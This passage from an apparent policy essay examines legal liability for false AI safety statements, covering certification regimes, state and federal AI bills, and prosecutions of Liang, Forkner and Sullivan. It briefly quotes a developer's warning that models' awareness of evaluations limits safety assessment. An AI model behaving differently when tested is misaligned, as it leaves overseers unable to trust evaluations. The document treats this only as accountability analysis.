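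The managers' letters bring problems to light and help the chief executive show a sufficient basis for the certificate, even if the managers signed without much thought. A manager who signs only an internal letter is not subject to the section 906 penalties. Section 303 of the Act does prohibit people acting under an officer's direction from fraudulently misleading the company's auditors, but only the SEC can enforce it in civil proceedings.

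At Davis-Besse, Prasoon Goyal signed the green sheet despite his doubts about the letter. Signing against his better judgement would have been harder if the form had included a question about how many nozzles the staff had been unable to inspect. The engineer in the invented case may not be able to say whether an entire model report is accurate, but can say whether each of the twelve tests ran on the version being released. In a useful sub-certification, the engineer would state that fact and have space to note exceptions.

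### New York's choice between compliance and admitted gaps

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms licensed in the state. Its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires most of them to file an annual declaration by April 15. Under a 2023 amendment to section 500.17(b), the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the declaration. If the firm has no such officer, the senior officer responsible for its cybersecurity programme signs instead.

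They must either certify that the firm "materially complied" with the rule during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify every section the firm failed to comply with, describe the nature and extent of the failures, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that the firm has already done so. The original 2017 rule provided only for a certificate of compliance.

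A certificate must rest on data and documents sufficient to determine and demonstrate material compliance. These may include reports or certifications from employees and outside vendors, so the rule explicitly allows sub-certification. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years and show them to the department on request. The records must identify the systems and processes that needed material improvement and describe the firm's plans for improving them.

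New York's form is closer to what an AI law would need than Sarbanes-Oxley is. The security chief's signature adds technical knowledge to the executive's authority, and an AI developer's head of safety could sign in the same way. The option to admit gaps also matters because a developer may fail to follow some of its own procedures in a given year, as Anthropic did in the first year of its policy. With a similar form, the company in the invented case could have reported that two tests never ran and said when it would run them.

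The rule does not define material compliance, which leaves some judgement to the signers, and it has no separate scale of penalties for them. In 2022 the cruise operator Carnival, which held New York insurance licences, agreed to pay $5 million to settle the department's findings that it had violated the rule and filed improper certifications for several years. The company paid, not the person who signed. New York's criminal law separately prohibits knowingly filing a false document with a public office, so a signer who lied could still be prosecuted.

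### The named manager in the UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers social media, search and other online services in the UK. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send a company a legally binding demand for information, called an information notice. It can require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to be in a position to ensure compliance with the notice. That manager may be criminally liable if the company commits an information offence, but does not certify anything.

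A company commits such an offence if it fails to comply with a notice, knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom materially false information, destroys requested documents, or hands over encrypted material to prevent Ofcom from understanding it. The named manager is also guilty if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The manager can defend themselves by showing that they were not a senior manager at the time, or that they did not know the company had named them. If the offence is failing to comply with the notice, they can also argue that they held the job too briefly after the notice arrived to do anything about it.

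The Online Safety Act uses different standards for the company and the manager. For false information, the company must have known or been reckless, but the manager's own fault can be closer to negligence. If Ofcom had similar powers over AI developers and asked one which planned tests had not been run, a head of safety named in the reply would have good reason to check the logs, since reading a one-word summary would hardly count as taking all reasonable steps.

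But the manager is liable only if the company has committed an offence. English courts have traditionally judged what a company knew by what its most senior people knew. If those people all honestly believed the summary, the junior engineer's knowledge might not count as the company's, and then the manager would not be liable either. A rule written for AI companies would have to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

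Ofcom has mostly fined companies over inaccurate or missing information. In July 2024, under an older law, it fined TikTok £1.875 million for supplying inaccurate data about its parental controls. In October 2025, it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer information requests under the Online Safety Act; 4chan disputes Ofcom's authority over it. By the end of 2025, no prosecution of a named manager under the Act's information offences was publicly known, so it is hard to tell how courts would interpret "all reasonable steps".

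### Which AI claims a person could sign

Company accounts are easier to certify than an assessment of a model's risk because accountants share standards for preparing them. An auditor can compare recorded revenue with contracts and bank statements. Many errors also surface eventually, because customers don't pay or the company runs short of cash.

Financial accounts involve a lot of judgement. Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 mainly reflects a non-cash charge on its convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Such a charge depends on estimates of value. An officer can still certify it because other accountants can examine the method and inputs, even if they would have reached a different number.

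There is no comparable agreement on how to measure a model's risk or on how much risk is too much. Test results may be misleading. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic warned that models' awareness of its evaluations creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Nor would a year without a catastrophe show that the risk was acceptable, since a one-in-fifty annual risk would usually produce none.

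Anthropic also told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A law that required its chief executive to certify that the safeguards are adequate would demand a guarantee the company says it cannot give. A less honest signer would sign anyway, but an honest one might refuse or add so many qualifications that the certificate meant little.

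Many other safety claims are factual enough to certify:

| Claim | Evidence that could prove it false | Could someone sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve planned tests ran on the released version before launch. | Test logs and version records | Yes |
| The misuse filter covered all customer traffic from April to June. | Server and outage records | Yes |
| The outside reviewers saw the unredacted report. | Access records and the reviewers' own account | Yes |
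| We have disclosed every safety incident we know of. | An internal report of another incident | Yes, if the law defines "incident" |
| We judge the risk of catastrophic misuse to be low. | Messages showing that the signer disagreed or held back contrary results | Only as a sincere opinion, with its basis |
| Our safeguards are adequate. | No agreed measure | No |

A developer's own procedures are a good source of claims for officers to certify. Anthropic's policy has sections on when risk reports are due, what the company may redact, and when external reviewers get access. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could sign a statement that the company followed each section during the year, with a list of exceptions like New York's.

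An opinion about risk can also imply facts. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a company's registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the speaker reached it. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors may assume that it made a meaningful inquiry first. A developer that calls a model's risk low similarly implies that it ran the relevant tests. The signer could certify that they honestly hold the judgement, and certify which tests support it and which results count against it. This would help others spot a bad judgement, though it wouldn't ensure that the judgement is correct.

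### What a stock listing changes for AI companies

Parts of the AI industry were already subject to Sarbanes-Oxley certification when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in June, and the parent companies of several other AI developers, including Google and Meta, were already public. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS report, nonetheless calls Anthropic the first frontier AI lab to go public.

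OpenAI has not gone public. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September it ruled out listing that year as its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised AI safety concerns (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). By December 1 the listing was expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). OpenAI's officers don't yet have to certify periodic reports, because a confidential draft does not trigger that duty.

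Anthropic's officers will have to certify its annual and quarterly reports under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Because the company had already published its third-quarter results, its first certified report should be the annual report for 2026, probably due by the end of March 2027. Section 302 does not cover the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, however, investors can sue the company's directors and anyone who signed the registration statement if it was materially false. These individuals can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that SEC staff can also ask a company to substantiate its claims while they review its filing.

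In that report, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the finance chief will have to declare that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. Their declaration will cover the section on risks, which will consist largely of warnings if it resembles the one in the registration statement. For example, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

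Warnings like this are hard to prove false, but they can mislead if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. The court that decided *Jensen* has allowed investors' claims on this basis against Facebook and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic warned in its filing that its safeguards might be "inadvertently disabled", in NDTV Profit's paraphrase. If an important safeguard had been off for a month and the officers knew it, repeating that warning without mentioning the outage could make their certificates false.

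The filing also contains facts that anyone with the records could check. It describes a September 2025 incident in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. If an annual report repeats this account, the officers who certify the report will be vouching for it.

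A certificate does not cover choices of emphasis unless they make the report misleading. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and presenting itself as a fairly normal business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said the same filing warned of extraordinary risks. Honest readers can disagree about emphasis without either having found a false statement.

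A listing adds much less accountability for statements outside the company's reports to the SEC. In September, Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week had gone to safety work. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety research spending in the draft prospectus. Officers would have to certify the 6 per cent figure if it appeared in an annual report, but not if it appeared only in a blog post or model report. Securities fraud law can still apply to uncertified statements.

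The company also has much control over how much safety information a filing includes. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a skipped test for biological-weapons risk could matter greatly to the public without affecting the next quarter's revenue. Anthropic would have some trouble arguing that safety in general is immaterial to investors, because it has told them that failing to manage AI risks could harm its brand, business and finances. It could still argue that a particular test was immaterial.

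Pay recovery would be even less useful against a false safety statement. Section 304 applies only when a company restates its accounts, and so do the newer stock-exchange rules, which require listed companies to recover excess incentive pay from executives even when there was no misconduct. If Anthropic had to withdraw a false claim about its tests but its accounts were correct, neither rule would require anyone to return a bonus.

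Shareholders could not vote out the signers on their own either. The seven co-founders together hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. Outside pressure would have to come mainly from the SEC and investors' lawsuits.

The biggest mismatch is that Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign the certification, but not Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief financial officer has no particular reason to know which model evaluations ran. Anthropic could ask the Responsible Scaling Officer and the evaluation teams for sub-certifications before its annual report, but the Act would not require them.

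## Who answers for false safety statements under AI laws and bills

A 2024 California bill would originally have required the chief technology officer of each large AI developer, or someone more senior, to certify every year under penalty of perjury that the company had followed the state's safety rules. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require this certification. Lawmakers removed the perjury penalty before passing the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The state laws enacted since then penalise the company for a false statement, as would the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026.

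### The perjury clause in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Its June 2024 version required the developer of such a model to send a new state office a certification of compliance each year, unless the model qualified for an exemption. The signer had to be "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". The certification also had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and test results, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent harm.

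The bill required two other certifications under penalty of perjury, but did not specify who should sign them. A developer had to certify its reasons if it claimed an exemption before training on the grounds that the new model would be no more capable than one known to be harmless. It also had to certify the methods and results of its capability tests within 30 days of releasing a model. The false claim about the twelve tests in the invented case would most likely have appeared in this second certification, and the company could have chosen a fairly junior person to sign it.

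The start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Opponents warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse a model. Wiener replied that this was false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie.

He was right about honest mistakes, but California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. The state's standard jury instructions include that rule and a defence for anyone who actually believed the statement. A technology chief who trusted a normally reliable summary would probably have been safe, but one who certified compliance with no idea whether the company had complied might not have been. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids much of this problem by letting officers certify accuracy as far as they know.

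Opponents also reasonably objected to what the signer had to vouch for. To claim an exemption under earlier versions, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, which is hard to do before the model exists. The June amendments replaced this with "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith could also stay in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the bill's other requirements.

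In August 2024 Wiener announced that he would remove the perjury provisions. He said opponents had misrepresented them and that civil penalties would be enough to deter lying to the government.

The version that the California Legislature passed still required the same senior officer to sign a statement of compliance to the attorney general every year, and within 30 days of a model's first release. The statement had to describe how the signer had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed, the testing that supported the statement and any third parties they had relied on. A technology chief who had read only a summary marked "complete" would have had to admit it or lie. In that respect the final clause was better than the original, which did not require the signer to explain how they knew the company had complied.

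The penalties for a false statement, however, were much weaker. The bill's main fine, up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction or other relief, but the bill set no fine for the officer who signed. A separate ban on false statements about the safety protocol covered only statements that already violated other state laws.

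In addition to a company officer's signature, the final bill required an annual outside audit with a certificate signed by the lead auditor. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act later adopted the requirement for the auditor's signature but not the officer's.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses, so the veto is little evidence for or against requiring officers to sign compliance statements.

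### Honest but unreasonable statements under SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. As part of that law, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars a developer of a frontier model, again one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own safety framework.

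Besides model reports, the ban could cover a blog post, a letter to a customer or an interview in which the chief executive speaks for the company. But it applies only to statements related to catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. A false claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice would usually not be covered.

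The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so the statement must meet both conditions. Suppose everyone who approved the model report in the invented case honestly believed that all twelve tests had run. If the summaries had always been reliable and someone had routinely compared them with the logs, the company should qualify for the exception. If two earlier summaries had wrongly listed tests as complete and nobody had checked this one, the belief was hardly reasonable, and the company could be in breach.

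The standard for a company is therefore close to negligence. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone lied, and the company would probably have to show that it qualifies for the exception. Like a nuclear operator under its duty of accuracy, the company can be liable even if nobody can establish who knew what.

An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lawmakers added the exception to address opponents' concerns. Without it, the ban would have come close to strict liability. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three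 others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended.

SB 53 protects the engineer but doesn't impose a duty on them. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. Lawmakers removed contractors from this provision, so an outside tester who knew about the two missing tests would have to rely on other laws for protection.

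### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature repealed the first version of the RAISE Act before it took effect and replaced it with a text much like California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same words as California's law for the ban and the exception. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

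In both states, the ban on lying about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the fines for breaking it apply only to large ones.

New York defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model, and a person can be an individual. This definition doesn't make employees liable, because the company trains the model. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that lists their owners and names three contacts, the first of whom handles the regulator's questions. If the statement contains false information, the regulator can fine the company $1,000 a day until the company corrects it. The Act doesn't make the contacts responsible for the statement's accuracy.

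An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the RAISE Act. The department's cybersecurity rule already requires two executives to sign an annual declaration. Under the Act, the office may issue rules to implement it and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could try to require a similar signed declaration from AI developers, although developers might argue that only the legislature can impose one. With or without that requirement, New York's existing ban on knowingly filing false documents would apply to the developers' staff.

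Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the penalties are the same as New York's, that the attorney general enforces them, and that private parties can't sue under the law. The law firm describes the exception to the ban on false statements as one for good faith and doesn't mention reasonableness. Wilson Sonsini, another firm, calls the ban similar to California's and New York's, so the Illinois exception probably requires both good faith and reasonableness, as theirs do.

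Illinois also requires an independent audit. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Large developers face the penalties for misleading statements, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

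A separate Illinois bill, *SB3444*, would have a developer certify to the attorney general that it had made a particular kind of agreement. The bill would prohibit false statements and material omissions in that certification. It is easy to check whether a company has an agreement, but the agreement reveals little about whether the company ran its tests.

### Misleading information under the EU AI Act

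The EU AI Act sets much larger fines for misleading a regulator. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion.

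This rule covers a company's answers to the Commission, not its public statements. A false claim in a published model report would not break the rule, but repeating the claim in reply to a formal request could. The Commission can largely overcome this limit by asking the company to confirm specific claims from its report.

The EU AI Act requires a company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, to draw up a signed declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The declaration gives the signer's name and job and identifies the company they signed for. The company takes responsibility for the declaration. Providers of general-purpose models don't have to make one.

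### What the FRONTIER Act would prohibit

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Under the bill, a developer could not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject that its model report must cover. Those subjects include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and other steps it took under its safety framework. The ban would therefore cover the invented claim about the twelve tests.

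The ban is narrower than the state versions. It covers only the model report, so a company could make the same false claim in a blog post without violating the ban. It also requires knowledge, so an honest but careless company would not be liable. The government would have to show that the company knew two tests were missing, and the company would answer that the engineer who knew had not written or approved the report. American courts have disagreed about when to combine different employees' knowledge and actions to find that a company acted knowingly.

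The federal ban is broader in one respect, because it does not require the inaccuracy to be material. It has the same exception as California's for statements that are both honest and reasonable, but a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely claim good faith. The exception might protect a deliberate simplification, such as describing a weapons test vaguely to avoid teaching readers how to build the weapon.

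The developer is liable for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. If a false report stayed online for 30 days, the government might seek up to $30 million, although the company could argue that it made the statement only once.

The largest developers would face a stricter rule for their reports on outside safety assessments. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. After each assessment, the company would have to send the government its own report on the findings. It could be fined for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report, and the U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't require proof that anyone knew about it.

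| Law or bill | False statements covered | State of mind | Who pays | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version | Certifications to the state | Knowledge, for perjury | The signer could go to prison | Chief technology officer or above, for the annual certification |
| SB 53 (California) | Any on catastrophic risk; for large developers, also on following the framework | No proof of intent; exception for honest and reasonable statements | Large developer, up to $1 million | Nobody |
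| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Large developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Catastrophic risk and following the framework | Good-faith exception, probably with reasonableness | Large developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Lead auditor |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Replies to the Commission's formal requests | Intent or negligence | Provider, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Nobody |
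| FRONTIER Act | Model report | Knowledge | Developer, up to $1 million per violation per day | Lead auditor; for the largest developers, also the verifier's lead partner |

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. If the clause displaced those laws' bans on false statements, developers would no longer be liable under them for careless falsehoods, or for lies outside the model report. General laws against fraud and deceptive business practices would still apply.

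### Outsiders sign, but the developer's officers don't

The FRONTIER Act requires signatures only from people outside the developer. The lead auditor must sign the annual audit of whether the company followed its framework. The verifier's lead partner must certify that the assessment report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. The partner must also sign an opinion on whether the company's planned fixes are adequate.

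None of the bill's nine sections requires a matching signature from an officer of the developer. After an assessment, the developer must send the government a report with the name and contact details of the verifier's lead partner, but the report need not name anyone responsible at the developer. The developer must also register three contacts, one of whom receives inquiries, and the auditor must examine whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement its framework and given them enough power to do it. Neither the contacts nor the senior staff have to vouch for what the developer publishes.

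An outside auditor's signature is useful because auditors have less reason to hide the company's failures, but they depend on what the company shows them. In US financial audits, the chief executive and finance chief normally sign a letter to the auditor saying they have provided all relevant records. The FRONTIER Act gives auditors access to records and staff but doesn't require such a letter. Auditors could insist on one anyway, since the bill requires them to follow generally accepted auditing practices. The Commerce Department official in charge of the new system could perhaps also require an officer's signature, using the power to set formats and procedures for developers' submissions.

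Verifiers take on less personal risk by signing than the wording above their signature suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives bill prohibits them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation but sets no fine for doing so. The verifying organisation could lose its licence. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the organisation only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

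The bill does include a criminal penalty that can apply to individuals, but it is for violating an emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could issue such an order to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed others to violate it, could receive up to ten years in prison. A chief executive who told staff to publish a false test result would face no penalty under the bill, though prosecutors might have other laws to use.

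### The White House accord and other proposals in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The executives' signatures therefore express a commitment about what their companies will do, without certifying that any past statement was true. The accord could still matter under SB 53. If a developer falsely told the public that it had set up the promised controls on catastrophic risk, that could be a materially false statement about how it manages the risk.

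A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy deals with liability for what AI agents do, not for what companies say about them.

### The federal crime of making false statements

US prosecutors can charge an employee who lies to the federal government without a new AI law. Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which they used against David Geisen, applies to anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement doesn't have to be sworn or signed. The law also covers using a document that the person knows contains a false statement. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

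The person also does not have to speak to the government directly. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defence contractor lied on a security form that he gave to his employer, which passed it to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he actually knew a federal agency was involved. In the invented case, an engineer who knowingly wrote a false "complete" on a summary could be at risk if the company sent that summary to federal officials. Prosecutors would still have to prove the engineer acted wilfully. Someone who deliberately got an unsuspecting colleague to submit the false statement could also be guilty.

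An engineer who merely stayed silent would be harder to charge. The statute covers concealing a material fact, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose it, and a company policy on reporting skipped tests may not create that duty.

The statement must also concern a federal matter, which is the bigger limit. A false answer to SEC staff about a registration statement would qualify, and a false written reply to a congressional committee's investigation could too. A model report that a company posts online to comply with California law doesn't obviously qualify, because no federal agency has asked for it. Reports to California's or New York's regulators would normally be outside the statute as well.

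The FRONTIER Act would change this because many safety statements would go to a federal official. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly summarise the risks from models they use internally. The bill's own ban on false statements doesn't cover these reports or summaries, but an employee who knowingly lied in one could be prosecuted under section 1001. The bill would therefore expose more individuals to criminal charges while displacing the stricter state rules for companies.

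Its effect on model reports is less certain. If a developer redacts anything in a published report, it must send the government an unredacted copy, so a deliberate lie in that copy would be a false statement to a federal agency. If the developer publishes the report in full, the bill normally doesn't require it to send a copy. Prosecutors could still argue that a report required by federal law is a federal matter, but the defence would reply that the developer addressed it to the public.

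## Cases against individuals accused of misdescribing a technology

US authorities can use general laws to pursue someone who misdescribes a technology. In the five cases below, they used laws on conspiracy, fraud and obstruction against an engineer, a test pilot, two security chiefs and a start-up founder. Two cases ended in convictions, one in an acquittal, and one when the regulator dropped its lawsuit. The fifth, over claims about AI, began in 2025. None of them concerned AI safety, but they raise the question of what a particular person knew when the false statement went out, which is the question on which the NRC lost its case against Geisen.

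### James Liang and the emissions software

James Liang worked in Volkswagen's diesel development department in Germany until 2008, and then for the company in California. Around 2006, he and his colleagues realised that the diesel engine they were designing for American cars could not both meet US pollution limits and satisfy customers. They designed software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, about half a million cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of pollutants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VW engineer from California pleads guilty to conspiracy in emissions scandal* (2016).

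Volkswagen gave regulators false assurances to get permission to sell the cars, and Liang attended some of the meetings where his colleagues gave them. Prosecutors charged him with a single count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. Conspiracy suited his role because a conspirator can be guilty without making the false statements himself.

Liang pleaded guilty in September 2016, so no jury had to decide what he knew. According to IBTimes UK's *Volkswagen engineer James Liang pleads guilty in US emission standards scandal*, he told the court he knew Volkswagen had not disclosed the software to US regulators. NBC Bay Area reported that the government also had several emails in German that pointed to others' involvement. Even without the emails, he would have struggled to claim ignorance, because software that detects a test has few legitimate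 uses.

Liang's lawyer said he was very remorseful and had acted out of loyalty to his employer. In August 2017 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. The sentence reflected his cooperation against the company and others, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*.

US prosecutors also charged people above him. Oliver Schmidt, who managed Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven years in prison. In 2018 prosecutors announced charges against Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive when the scandal broke. He has denied wrongdoing and has not stood trial in the United States.

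### Mark Forkner and the flight-control software

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. He dealt with the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much training pilots need before they fly a new model. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to need very little training.

The MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing first intended it to operate only outside normal flight, and Forkner asked the FAA to leave it out of the training. In March 2016 Boeing changed the software so it could also operate at lower speeds. MCAS later played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

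Prosecutors alleged that Forkner learned of the change and hid it from the FAA. They said this saved Boeing tens of millions of dollars that it would have owed airlines for extra training, according to *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* (Koenig, 2022). He went to trial on four counts of wire fraud. Wire fraud law protects money and property, so prosecutors had to present a misleading account of safety software as a scheme to cheat airlines.

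The best-known evidence was a chat with a colleague in November 2016. Forkner described MCAS behaving erratically at low speed in a flight simulator, and wrote that he had basically lied to the regulators, adding "unknowingly". That word suggests his earlier statements had been honest, so the prosecution's case depended on his not telling the FAA about the change afterwards. His lawyers said the chat was about a faulty simulator.

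At trial, Mark Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a set of slides by his lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin, says the FAA knew about the change anyway and calls him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame. The jury acquitted him on March 23, 2022, after deliberating for less than two hours.

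Boeing had already agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department, in which it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. Flying reported that Forkner was nonetheless the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. A company may agree to say its employees lied because settling is cheaper or safer than going to trial. The employees have no say in that account, and a jury may not believe it.

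The head of safety in the invented case could be in much the same position as Forkner, since both passed on technical facts that other people controlled. If the engineer had sent the head of safety a message about the two missing tests, a prosecutor would want to know when the head of safety read it and what they told the regulator afterward.

### Joseph Sullivan and the second breach at Uber

Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company's data security. In 2014, a hacker had found a login key in code on a public website and used it to download records on tens of thousands of drivers. Sullivan gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security, testified about encryption, and supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the agency.

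In October 2016 hackers got in by a similar route and downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people. Uber did not tell the FTC. According to McKeown's (2025) opinion for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, Sullivan and other staff tracked the hackers down and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Uber paid them $100,000. The agreement presented the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, and left the old ones uncorrected.

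A jury convicted former Uber executive Joe Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing someone else's serious crime. He received three years' probation, as Dissent (2025) notes in *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

The evidence of knowledge was much stronger than in Forkner's case:

- Sullivan and his team recognised that he had just testified on this very subject, and that news of the breach would "play very badly" given what Uber had told the FTC.
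- He helped to draft the non-disclosure agreement, which left out the fact that the hackers had downloaded data.
- He told other employees that Uber's general counsel knew what was happening, but he had not told the general counsel.
- In 2017 he told the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded no data. Khosrowshahi fired him after learning the truth.

Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had authorised the hack after the fact, or at least that he reasonably believed it had. McKeown replied that an agreement meant to authorise the hack would have described it accurately. Sullivan also pointed out that he had told Uber's then chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the breach. The court held that this did not clear Sullivan of causing Uber to withhold the breach from the FTC. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, and the court made no finding that he had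 misled anyone.

Sullivan's argument about silence matters most for AI companies. He said the judge should have told the jury that it could convict him for withholding information only if he personally had a duty to disclose it. The appeals court did not decide whether he was right. It upheld the conviction because Uber had a duty, and the jury must have found that Sullivan wilfully caused the company to breach it. An employee with no duty to disclose can therefore be guilty of wilfully causing the company to breach its duty.

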